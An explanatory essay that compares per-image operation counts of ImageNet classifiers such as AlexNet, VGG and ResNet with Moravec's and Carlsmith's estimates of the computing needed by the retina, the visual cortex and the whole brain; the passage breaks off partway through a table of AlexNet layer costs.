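# Image classifiers from AlexNet to ResNet compared with retina-based estimates of the computing needed for human vision

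## What is being compared, and in which units?

An image classifier is a computer program that names what is in a photograph. Between 2012 and 2015, from AlexNet to ResNet, one kind of classifier called the convolutional neural network improved until its error rate on the ImageNet challenge, the field's main test, was below the reported human rate. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, would take about 1,000 million computer instructions per second, and that matching the whole brain would take 100,000 times as much. No machine yet does everything a brain does, so the whole-brain figure can't be checked against one. For vision, the estimates can at least be compared with programs that do a visual task people also do, and whose operations anyone can count.

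Moravec estimated the brain's computing power in order to predict when humanlike machines would arrive. He thought AI programs improved about as fast as researchers got access to faster computers, and that from 1960 to 1990 most of those researchers had been limited to machines running about a million instructions per second. He therefore expected the arrival of humanlike machines to depend largely on the price of computing. The biggest experimental supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his figure for the brain, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, too much to spend on imitating one person. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which the price trend put in the 2020s. This prediction required an estimate of how much computing a brain needs, and he based his on the retina because biologists understood it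 fairly well and robot vision programs already did something similar.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, returned to the question for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when AI systems could do the tasks people do. Carlsmith calls this way of estimating the "functional method". It starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already approximate, estimates how much computation the machine needs, and scales that up to the whole brain. He gives it less weight than estimates built up from neurons and synapses. He also repeats the standard objection to hardware forecasts that a fast enough computer is no use without the right software, which Moravec accepted too.

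### The ImageNet challenge

The contest ran every year from 2010. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe how they built it. From 2012, entrants received 1,281,167 training photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and another 50,000 for checking their programs. They then ran the programs on 100,000 test photographs, whose labels the organisers withheld, and submitted the answers. The pictures came from the internet, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk voted on whether each one matched its category. Many of the categories are more specific than everyday terms, including 120 breeds of dog. When the organisers checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels, or about 0.3%.

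Each photograph has only one label, even if it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that contains both a strawberry and an apple. A program can't determine from the picture which of the two the label refers to, so the organisers allowed five guesses per image and gave the point if any of them matched the label. For this picture, a program that answers apple, lemon, strawberry, fig and orange gets the point, but one that answers apple, lemon, fig, orange and pineapple gets nothing, even though the picture contains an apple.

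The top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the program's five guesses matches the label. A program that misses on 5,000 of the 100,000 images has a top-5 error of 5%. Random guessing would give 99.5%, since five guesses cover five of the 1,000 categories. The organisers also tried a stricter score, top-1 error, which counts only the program's most confident guess. Both programs above would have failed under that score. The two scores ranked the entrants in the same order, so the contest used only top-5 error from 2012 on.

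### From pixels to category scores

The winners of the first two contests applied a learned classifier to descriptions of image patches that researchers had designed by hand. Convolutional networks, which also learn the descriptions, took over in 2012.

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. At 224 pixels a side, a common size for these networks, that makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. The network slides small filters across this grid. Each filter is also a block of numbers, called weights. A filter three pixels high, three wide and three colours deep has 27 weights. At each position, the computer multiplies each weight by the image value beneath it and adds up the 27 products. The total is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter, such as a dark area meeting a light one, and small or negative where it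 doesn't. The totals from all positions form a new grid showing where in the photograph that pattern occurs.

A layer of the network has dozens or hundreds of filters, each of which produces a map. The network then replaces the negative totals with zero. Without a step like this, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The next layer's filters slide over the maps instead of the pixels, so they can respond to combinations, such as edges that meet in a corner or a repeated texture. After some layers, the network also shrinks the maps, for example by keeping only the largest number in each two-by-two block, so that later filters take in a larger part of the photograph. The last layer combines the remaining numbers into 1,000 scores, one for each category, and the five categories with the highest scores are the network's five guesses.

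A training program sets the network's weights, starting from random values. It runs a labelled photograph through the network, compares the scores with the label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then does the same with the next photograph, going through the whole training set many times.

The cost of a layer follows from the sliding. Take 64 filters of the kind just described and let each stop at every pixel (the sizes are an illustration, and the arithmetic is original to it):

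- positions per filter: 224 × 224 = 50,176
- multiplications per position: 27
- total for 64 filters: 50,176 × 27 × 64 ≈ 87 million multiplications, each followed by an addition

This layer has only 64 × 27 = 1,728 weights, but it uses each of them about 50,000 times, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much computing a network does. The amount of computing also depends heavily on the size of the image, as the general formulas in *Measuring what Really Matters* (2021) show. With a photograph of 448 pixels a side, the layer would do four times as much computing with the same 1,728 weights.

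### Instructions, FLOP and multiply-adds

Moravec counted instructions, which are the elementary steps of a computer program, such as fetching a number from memory, adding two numbers, or jumping to another place in the program. In millions of instructions per second (MIPS), his figure is 1,000 for the retina and 100 million for the whole brain.

People who work on neural networks count floating-point operations, or FLOP, instead. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Researchers don't agree on how to count them. The innermost step of a convolution is a multiplication followed by an addition, which makes two operations. But *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses "FLOPs" and "multiply-adds" interchangeably, so it would count 87 million FLOPs for a layer like the one above, rather than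 173 million. *A Highly Effective Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks with Modified Beam-Search* (2021) also counts the pair as one, and warns that the literature has no clear consensus. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) counts it as two, and doubles the figures it takes from computer vision papers, which usually count it as one. This difference doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because published counts for the same network differ by a factor of two to four, according to *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017).

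MIPS ratings are worse for comparing computers. The same program turns into different numbers of instructions on different computers, so the textbook *Structure of Computer Systems* rules out using MIPS to compare machines with different instruction sets. The rating could be wrong even for a single machine. In the 1980s the usual reference machine was a minicomputer, the VAX-11/780, which everyone assumed ran at 1 MIPS. According to a textbook supplement, *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS*, it was four years before Joel Emer, an engineer at the company that made it, measured the machine under a normal load and got 0.5. By then "VAX MIPS" had become a separate unit. As Michael Slater explained in an editorial on benchmarks, a rating of 10 VAX MIPS meant that a computer was ten times as fast as a VAX, usually on one particular test program, not that it ran 10 million instructions per second.

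Manufacturers also liked to quote peak speeds. The supplement gives the example of Intel's i860 chip, which had a peak speed more than five times that of a rival, the R3000. But the R3000 was about 15% faster on a standard set of real programs.

From here on, one multiply-add counts as two FLOP, and one FLOP counts as one instruction. Figures from papers that count a multiply-add as one FLOP are doubled to match this convention. Treating a FLOP as an instruction is an approximation, and it could bias the comparison in either direction.

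By a rough count of a typical loop, a simple processor of the 1990s needed six instructions for one multiply-add: fetch the pixel value, fetch the weight, multiply, add, advance a counter, and check whether to repeat. A multiply-add is two FLOP, so this is about three instructions per FLOP. Moravec counts all of these instructions, so his method would give a network roughly three times the figure that the FLOP convention gives. On newer chips, a single instruction can carry out many multiply-adds at once, so the instruction count would be lower than the FLOP count.

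For a study of what it would take to emulate a brain, researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre in Oxford, compared the MIPS and FLOP/s (FLOP per second) ratings of computers that had both. The ratings rose together, with a correlation of 0.79 between their logarithms, and FLOP/s grew as MIPS to the power 0.89. A machine with 1,000 times the MIPS would therefore typically have about 470 times the FLOP/s. That is reassuring, but the ratio between the two ratings varied from machine to machine by at least a factor of 100. The ratings describe hardware and don't count the operations a given program performs, so they bear on the convention only indirectly, but the variation suggests that it would be unwise to trust the convention very far.

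A factor of ten either way seems a fair allowance for the choice of units, though this is a judgement and nobody has measured it. If a classifier comes out at three times the retina figure, the difference means almost nothing, but the choice of units can't explain a thousandfold difference.

FLOP/s and MIPS mostly reflect how fast a computer performs single operations. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* points out that a computer must also move information between its parts, which takes additional time and space. Carlsmith likewise notes that the parts that do the arithmetic sit idle without enough memory or fast enough access to it. His estimates assume that a machine has plenty of both, as does any comparison in FLOP, including the ones that follow.

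### Per image, per second, and in training

A FLOP count is an amount of work, while FLOP/s is a rate. The two are easy to confuse because many papers write "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the rate, and some use either for both. The difference matters when reading Moravec's article. He rates the task of finding three-dimensional objects in clutter at 10,000 MIPS, and cites as evidence programs that did it in about an hour at 10 MIPS. An hour at 10 MIPS is 10 million × 3,600 = 36 billion instructions, which would take 3.6 seconds at 10,000 MIPS. His rating is higher only because it assumes the same work has to be finished in seconds.

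A classifier's computation is measured in FLOP per image, but the retina figure is a rate per second, so comparing them requires assuming how many images the network must process each second. Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten. At that rate, a network that needs 2 billion FLOP per image would have to run at 20 billion FLOP/s, but it would need only 2 billion FLOP/s if one image per second were enough. The ImageNet challenge didn't set a rate, because it scored classifiers on their answers, not their speed.

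All of this concerns networks that have already been trained. Running a trained network on a new image is called inference, and it takes far less computation than training. For one version of ResNet, Carlsmith reports that training took about a billion times as many operations as classifying a single image. Moravec expected a split of this sort. Large computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, would do the learning once, and the results would be copied into any number of cheap machines. Carlsmith's ratio fits this plan rather well. If the robot's own processor takes a tenth of a second per image, training would keep it busy for about three years, while the factory computer would finish in a little over a day.

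Moravec's retina figure is best compared with a classifier's inference compute. He estimated the computing a finished vision program needs, frame after frame, to produce the signals that leave the eye. He didn't include the computing needed to develop the program, or the evolution of the eye. Training compute still matters a great deal to forecasters, because a classifier must be trained before it can be run.

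## How did Moravec arrive at 1,000 MIPS for the retina, and is the figure sound?

Light-sensitive cells in the retina send signals through three kinds of intermediate cell to the ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve and carry the result to the brain. Moravec estimated that the retina has about 100 million neurons, but only about a million are ganglion cells, so the retina has to condense what it receives. Each fibre covers one small patch of the scene and mainly signals that the patch is lighter or darker than its surroundings, or that its brightness has just changed. Robot vision programs look for the same two things, edges and motion, and Moravec knew from writing such programs how many instructions they took.

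### A million fibres, 100 instructions, ten images

His calculation has three inputs:

- fibres in the optic nerve, each carrying one edge or motion detection per image: 1,000,000
- computer instructions per detection: 100
- images per second: 10
- total: 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The number of fibres comes from anatomy, and Moravec's critics accept it. He based the figure of 100 instructions on his own experience, but it can be checked against an essay he wrote as a student at Stanford, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976). The essay describes a simple operation that makes edges stand out by subtracting the average brightness of the neighbourhood from each pixel. On a PDP-10, the standard computer of AI research at the time, a tightly written program needed at least 160 seconds to do this to a picture of a million pixels.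 The machine ran about a million instructions per second, so the operation took roughly 160 instructions per pixel.

The figure also looks reasonable if we count the arithmetic operations it allows. At six instructions per multiply-add, 100 instructions allow about 16 multiply-adds, enough to apply a 4×4-pixel filter. That is adequate for a small edge detector in efficient code but too little for anything larger. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) allowed "a few hundred" instructions per detection and put the retina at "over 1,000 MIPS". With 300 instructions per detection, the total would be 3,000 MIPS.

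The rate of ten images per second is easier to dispute. People stop being able to tell separate images apart at roughly that rate, but Carlsmith points out that Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, also mentions that people can still see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second. The choice of rate alone can raise the retina figure tenfold. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989) made nearly the same calculation but assumed 100 additions per ganglion cell, 100 times a second, and got 10 billion operations per second for the retina.

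A 1,000 MIPS computer could execute ten instructions per second for each of the retina's 100 million neurons, which is too few for any program to simulate a neuron. Moravec's whole-brain figure allows 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, and he thought even this was probably too few to simulate a real one. He didn't intend to simulate individual neurons, but had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together.

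### From one trillion to 100 trillion

Before using the retina, Moravec made a cruder estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s he was working on stereo vision, which judges distance by comparing two views of a scene, and found the PDP-10 computer hopelessly slow for it. To estimate how much more speed he needed, he compared the number of switching operations in the brain with the number in computer circuits. He arrived at about a trillion operations per second for the whole brain, a figure he first wrote up in 1974.

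The 1976 essay gives a version of this method in detail. It assumes that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not firing, and that each can change state a thousand times a second, for a total of 40 trillion bits of change per second. Moravec then rated the PDP-10 in the same way. In a microsecond it could execute one of 2^5 instructions on one of 2^4 internal registers and one of 2^18 memory locations. Choosing among these 2^27 possibilities is worth 27 bits, so the machine's upper limit was 27 million bits per second. He concluded that the brain was equivalent to about a million PDP-10s, or roughly a trillion instructions per second.

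The same essay contains a second estimate, which starts from vision. Moravec assumed that the visual cortex works as hard as the retina, with each layer of neurons applying another simple operation to the results of the one before. He took the cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer needed for one operation. This gave 1,000 operations on every image, ten images per second, and 160 seconds of PDP-10 time per operation:

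- 1,000 × 10 × 160 = 1.6 million PDP-10s

He then cut this to 100,000, on the grounds that a program needn't apply every operation to every part of every picture.

Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, was unconvinced. A slow computer can do the same work as a fast one if its users wait long enough, and McCarthy (1976) calculated how long in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the newer KL-10 they would take about nine hours. If machine vision lacked only computing power, somebody should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture. McCarthy doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power, but he allowed that the shortest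 path to AI might well include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

This is a good objection to the view that hardware was the only obstacle. It weakens the estimate less, since a program needs a certain amount of computing whether or not anyone knows how to write it. Slow machines also make it harder to find the program. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) describes writing software to steer a vehicle by television camera. Each frame took several minutes to process, and he often couldn't tell whether a change had helped until the program had processed tens of frames. He couldn't try ideas that would have made it another 10 or 100 times slower, because a typical run would have taken days or weeks.

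For *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec again started from the retina. He estimated a billion operations per second for the retina and ten trillion for the brain. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) equates these to one Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the day, and 10,000 Cray 2s. He later said he had scaled up by the number of neurons, but the multiplier of 10,000 is puzzling because his 1998 article gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. He may already have been making some allowance for size, because Carlsmith quotes *Mind Children* as describing the retina's neurons as "smaller and more tightly packed than average".

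In 1998 Moravec switched from scaling the retina figure by neuron count to scaling it by volume. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, was "about 100,000 times as large as the retina", so he multiplied the retina's billion instructions per second by 100,000 to get 100 trillion for the whole brain. His reason was that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, so scaling by neuron count underestimates the brain's computing power. The change raised his estimate tenfold but hardly affected his forecast, because the cost of computing had fallen faster than he had expected.

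Moravec offered chess as a check on the new figure. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did work that would have required about 3 million MIPS on a general-purpose computer. That is about a thirtieth of the whole-brain figure, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured how much of their brainpower grandmasters can apply to the game. If Deep Blue had needed ten times as much computing, a third would have sounded plausible too, so this comparison supports the estimate only weakly.

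### The ladder of vision tasks

Moravec also listed what thirty years of computer vision had achieved at different speeds:

| Computer speed | What it was enough for |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Tracking a white line or white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Following complex grey patches, as in smart bombs, cruise missiles and early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Following moderately unpredictable features such as roads, as in the long drives of the Navlab vehicles |
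| 1,000 MIPS | Coarse three-dimensional awareness of the surroundings, as in several stereo vision programs |
| 10,000 MIPS | Finding three-dimensional objects in clutter |

Moravec stopped there because he had no further evidence. Computers had too little memory for much more elaborate experiments, which would have taken longer than a researcher's career to produce results.

One of the programs behind the ladder's 1,000 MIPS entry was Moravec's own. By 2000 it could process more than one stereo view per second at that speed and build a three-dimensional map of a room, which was enough for a robot moving slowly indoors. This does not confirm the retina figure, because the ladder lists the computing needed for finished tasks, while the retina figure covers a first stage that serves all of them. A program that follows a white line can ignore nearly everything else in view, but the retina processes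 the whole scene before the rest of the brain has determined what matters in it. Sorting photographs into categories isn't on the ladder, and the nearest entry is probably the last one, at ten times the retina figure.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different problem in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), when the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published Moravec's article. He observed that progress had followed computer speed in fields such as image analysis, speech recognition and chess, which many AI researchers had avoided because they expected speed to be the limit there. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge. The link between speed and progress in the avoided fields is therefore decent evidence that vision needs a lot of computing, which is all that matters for a comparison with image classifiers, but poor evidence about the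 rest of intelligence.

### What else the retina does

Edges and motion aren't the whole of the retina's work. Carlsmith lists several other things that neuroscientists have found it doing:

- It anticipates motion. Light-sensitive cells respond with a delay, so signals about a moving object ought to trail behind the object, and the retina makes up for this.
- It responds to missing events. After a regular series of flashes, it can signal that the next one has failed to appear.
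- It adapts to the light. Brightness varies about a billionfold over a day, while a neuron's firing rate can vary only about a hundredfold, so the retina has to keep adjusting its sensitivity.
- It suppresses signals during the rapid eye movements called saccades, when the image sweeps across it too fast to be useful.

Some of these functions probably need little computing. Markus Meister, a neuroscientist at Caltech who studies the retina, discussed light adaptation with Carlsmith for the 2020 report. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), a model with just three variables gets adaptation about 80% right, and a working model of the retina would use most of its computing for the ordinary path from light to output.

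Variety among the ganglion cells could matter more. People have about 20 types, which "all do very different things", according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky* (2020), a record of the views of a Stanford researcher developing an artificial retina. Moravec's million fibres already include every type, so the variety doesn't add outputs to his count, but it makes 100 instructions per output less likely to be enough.

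Another approach is to charge for every connection. Carlsmith cites an estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar of at least 10 billion FLOP/s for the retina, which allows one multiplication per synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, 12 times a second. This corresponds to about a billion synapses. Retina models often work in steps of 10 milliseconds, and at that pace, with a full multiply-add for each synapse, the total would be larger (this extension of Sarpeshkar's estimate is new here):

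- 1 billion synapses × 2 FLOP × 100 steps per second = 200 billion FLOP/s

That is 200 times the retina figure. It does not account for programs that do the work of many synapses with a few instructions, and Moravec relied on such savings.

### Networks that predict the retina's output

Estimates based on neural networks that imitate the retina cell by cell are much higher. To build one, researchers show natural scenes to a piece of retina, record when its ganglion cells fire, and train a network to predict the firing from the images. Carlsmith calculates the computing needed to run two such networks, by Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) and Batty and colleagues (2017).

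The first is a convolutional network with three layers. It takes in a black-and-white patch of 50 × 50 pixels over the last 40 time steps of 10 milliseconds, or 0.4 seconds of video. Stephen Baccus of Stanford, one of its developers, gave Carlsmith the operation count, which appears in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020):

- first layer: 36 × 36 × 8 units, each with a filter covering 15 × 15 pixels and 40 time steps, about 187 million FLOP
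- second layer: 26 × 26 × 8 units, each with a filter covering 11 × 11 positions in 8 maps, about 10 million FLOP
- output for one ganglion cell: about 11,000 FLOP
- total: about 197 million FLOP every 10 milliseconds, or 20 billion FLOP/s

This is 20 times the retina figure, and it covers only one ganglion cell. But a second cell can reuse the first two layers and adds only 11,000 FLOP per step, so the computing needed per cell depends on how many cells can share a network. A typical experiment records 5 to 15 cells. Baccus could easily imagine 2,500 sharing a network, one for each pixel of the input, which would bring the total to 22.4 billion FLOP/s, or about 9 million per cell. Carlsmith rounds this to 10 million and multiplies by a million ganglion cells, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole retina. He admits he has no firm basis for choosing how many cells share a network, and if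 only ten could, the same method would give about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

Batty and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next, on recordings from primates. Carlsmith estimates that the network needs about 100,000 FLOP for each step of 0.83 milliseconds, or roughly 100 million FLOP/s. Because he is unsure how much more computation additional cells would require, he assumes that each cell needs an entire network and arrives at 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina. This is probably too high for that network, because Batty and colleagues shared it between cells.

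These results are 10,000 and 100,000 times the retina figure, a difference far too large for the choice of units to explain. Neither network models the whole retina. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' network reached a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recorded responses, compared with about 0.8 between the retina's own responses to repeated showings of the same scene. But the recordings came from salamanders, and Baccus's lab had barely tested dim light and hadn't yet checked whether the model captured how neighbouring cells fire together. Baccus thought that full models were close and that a fairly small network would probably be enough, while Chichilnisky, whose lab had recorded from about 500,000 ganglion cells, said the field was "not that close" to reproducing the retina's code. More complete models could need more computation.

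There are stronger reasons to think that these models use more computing than the job requires. The researchers were trying to predict responses accurately and had little need to limit computation. In the convolutional network, the first layer accounts for about 95% of the operations, because each of its units performs 15 × 15 × 40 = 9,000 multiplications at every step. If its filters could be split into a part that covers space and a part that covers time, each unit would need 225 + 40 = 265 multiplications, about a thirty-fourth as many. It is unclear whether the filters would still work as well, but Baccus expected that his models could be simpler if they included some mechanisms from real retinal cells. Carlsmith also notes that some image classifiers process much larger images with about as many FLOP/s.

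Moravec's defenders can also reply that predicting spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send, is a different job from detecting edges. A network trained to match recordings must reproduce how strongly each cell responds from moment to moment, including quirks of nerve tissue that may make no difference to what an animal sees. Moravec asked only for a program that finds the same edges and movements, which is what a robot needs. Carlsmith thinks this difference may explain part of the gap. The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter expected the count for edges and motion to be right. If it is, Carlsmith would be surprised if the functions Moravec left out multiplied the computing needed by 10,000 or 100,000.

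Matching spikes isn't an ideal standard either. Baccus gave the example of a model that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes. The mistake might barely lower the model's correlation with the real retina, but it would matter a great deal to the animal. An artificial retina that let blind people see would be a better test of how much computing is enough. As of 2019, people with retinal implants were still functionally blind, but Meister attributed this to the electrodes, which stimulate many nerve fibres at once, not to a lack of computing.

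The figure of 1,000 MIPS is about right for the work it covers, a million simple detections ten times a second, but it is probably too low for everything the retina does. Using Merkle's faster rate would make it ten times higher, and counting every synapse would make it 200 times higher. The network models' figures of 10^13 and 10^14 look more like the computing needed to reproduce the retina's signals with tools that nobody has tried to make efficient.

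### Scaling by volume, neurons or synapses

The step from the retina to the brain is less certain, and Moravec called it a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". Part of the risk is uncertainty about the retina's size. If a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is 100,000 times as large as the retina, the retina measures 0.015 cubic centimetres, but Moravec's own descriptions suggest a larger one. In 1998 he described it as less than a square centimetre in area and half a millimetre thick, or a little under 0.05 cubic centimetres. In 2000 he described it as two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, or about 0.03. Carlsmith reports a much larger figure from Sarpeshkar, 0.4 cubic centimetres, based on an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres. That would make the brain only about 4,000 times as large as the retina.

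Simple geometry suggests that the retina's true size lies between the two estimates. A human eyeball is about 24 millimetres across, so its surface area is about 1,800 square millimetres. Sarpeshkar's retina is too large to fit inside, while Moravec's 1998 retina would cover less than a sixteenth of that area. A retina of Sarpeshkar's thickness that lined two-thirds of the eyeball would have a volume of about 0.2 cubic centimetres. The brain is about 7,500 times as large, which would lower the whole-brain figure from 100 million MIPS to 7.5 million. This calculation is rough, and neither Moravec nor Carlsmith makes it, but it suggests that Moravec's multiplier was more than ten times too high, even if volume is the right basis for scaling.

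Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the Future of Humanity Institute's study of brain emulation, argued in the 1998 commentary that the volumes of the retina and the brain couldn't be compared because the two tissues differ in structure and work under different constraints. The retina has to be a thin sheet, which lengthens the distances between its cells, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute more in the same space. Sandberg preferred to compare neuron counts, and he put the brain at 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS for the brain might be too small by a factor of ten or 100. But multiplying Moravec's 1,000 MIPS for the retina by Sandberg's ratios gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure for the brain too large by the same factors.

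Moravec replied that two small neurons take the same energy and materials as one twice the size. He therefore expected evolution to maximize the computing done per unit of volume, however many cells that took. A neuron with 10,000 synapses, he suggested, might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He was less sure whether the retina is typical. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin, that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into other tissue, in which case the whole-brain figure is too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, which may have allowed better designs, in which case the figure is too low.

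Moravec's argument about cost is reasonable, but it matters less if the retina has a volume of 0.2 cubic centimetres. The ratio of brain to retina volume then gives a multiplier of about 7,500, which is within Sandberg's range for neurons. Most of the difference between the two men's multipliers came from Moravec's very low figure for the retina's volume.

Synapses are another matter. Carlsmith compares five ways of scaling up and applies each to three starting points: the retina figure and the two network models. The results are in operations per second for the whole brain:

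| Basis | Brain as a multiple of the retina | From the retina figure (10^9) | From the convolutional network (10^13) | From the recurrent network (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
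| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of 100 million. The choice of basis for scaling accounts for a factor of 1,000, and the estimate of the retina's computing accounts for a factor of 100,000, so the retina estimate is the larger source of uncertainty.

Scaling by synapses gives the highest estimate because neurons in the cortex have far more connections than those in the retina, up to tens of thousands of inputs each. If most of the brain's computing happens at synapses, Moravec's 100 trillion instructions per second is at the bottom of the range. Sandberg also based an estimate on connections. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of 100 neurons, assumed that each column connects to 1% of the others, and allowed one instruction for every signal between them. His result was 10 billion MIPS, 100 times Moravec's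 figure. Moravec answered that it is a mistake to count switching events, because the same number of them can yield very different amounts of finished computation. This criticism is fair, and it applies equally to his own 1974 estimate.

The retina specialists whom Carlsmith interviewed were fairly open to scaling up from the retina to the brain, with reservations. Asked whether neurons in the cortex would take about as much computing to model as those in the retina, Baccus said "maybe", and thought a comparison by volume might work. His main worry was feedback. Signals in the retina run almost entirely in one direction, but regions of the cortex constantly send signals back to one another, so exact timing may matter more there. Meister was sympathetic to using the retina to set an upper limit for the brain. He expected machines to need less computing than that, since the brain uses many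 noisy neurons to represent what a silicon chip can store reliably in one place.

### What the scaling implies for the visual cortex

An image classifier does more than a retina and far less than a whole brain, so the useful comparison is with the parts of the brain that handle vision. Moravec's scaling by volume sets a budget for any region, although he didn't publish budgets for these ones. The calculations that follow are new here:

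- computing per cubic centimetre of brain: 100 trillion ÷ 1,500 ≈ 67 billion instructions per second
- V1, the primary visual cortex, at 11 cubic centimetres: 67 billion × 11 ≈ 730 billion instructions per second, or roughly 700,000 MIPS

The V1 volume of 11 cubic centimetres, for both halves of the brain, is a working assumption, not a measurement. The computing budget is proportional to this volume, so a V1 of 8 cubic centimetres would get about 530,000 MIPS, and one of 15 would get about a million.

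The volume of the whole visual cortex is even less certain. According to Moravec, it contains ten billion of the brain's 100 billion neurons. If it also takes up a tenth of the brain's volume, or 150 cubic centimetres, its estimated computing requirement is 10 million MIPS, 10,000 times the retina figure.

The problem with the size of the retina affects both budgets. At 0.2 cubic centimetres, the retina would perform 5 billion instructions per second per cubic centimetre instead of 67 billion. V1 would then get about 55,000 MIPS, and the visual cortex about 750,000. The second number falls between Moravec's two 1976 estimates for the human visual system, which were 1.6 million PDP-10s, each running at about 1 MIPS, and a reduced figure of 100,000. The two methods are only partly independent, since both assume that the cortex computes about as intensively as the retina. For comparison with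 a classifier, a fair range is 55,000 to 700,000 MIPS for V1 and 750,000 to 10 million MIPS for the whole visual cortex, provided that the retina needs no more than 1,000 MIPS.

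## How many operations do AlexNet, VGG and ResNet use on one image?

In a single pass over an image, AlexNet uses about 0.7 billion multiply-adds, ResNet-152 11.3 billion and VGG-19 19.6 billion. These counts are fairly reliable because they follow from the sizes of the layers. The systems behind the famous error rates used far more, because they ran several networks over many versions of each photograph and averaged the answers. The system that reached a 4.94% error rate in February 2015 needed roughly 2.7 trillion multiply-adds per image, or about 5 trillion FLOP, though this estimate rests on several assumptions.

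### The cost of one layer

A convolutional layer produces one number for each filter at each position, and each of those numbers takes one multiply-add per weight in the filter:

- multiply-adds = output height × output width × number of filters × filter height × filter width × input channels

The input channels are the three colours in the first layer and the previous layer's maps in every later one. *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* (He and Sun, 2014) uses this formula to compare designs. The formula leaves out the layers at the end of the network and the steps that shrink the maps, which He and Sun say often take 5 to 10% of the computing time.

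AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels high, 11 wide and three colours deep. They move four pixels at a time, so a photograph 224 pixels wide, with a little padding at the edge, has room for 55 positions in each direction:

- numbers produced: 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400
- multiply-adds for each: 11 × 11 × 3 = 363
- total: 290,400 × 363 ≈ 105 million multiply-adds

If the filters moved one pixel at a time instead of four, the layer would need 16 times as many multiply-adds, or 1.7 billion, which is more than twice what the whole network uses.

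The last layers of most of these networks are fully connected, meaning every output has its own weight for every input. A fully connected layer uses each weight once per image, so it performs as many multiply-adds as the number of inputs times the number of outputs. AlexNet's first fully connected layer takes 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers and produces 4,096, so it has 37.7 million weights and performs 37.7 million multiply-adds.

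### What each network changed

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, built AlexNet from five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, with 60 million parameters, the numbers that training sets. *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (2014) lists the filters of a lightly modified copy, and the formula gives the rest (the calculation is new here):

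| AlexNet layer | Output | Multiply-adds (millions) | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 105 | 0.03 |
| Convolution 2 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 224 | 0.31 |
| Convolution 3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 150 | 0.88 |
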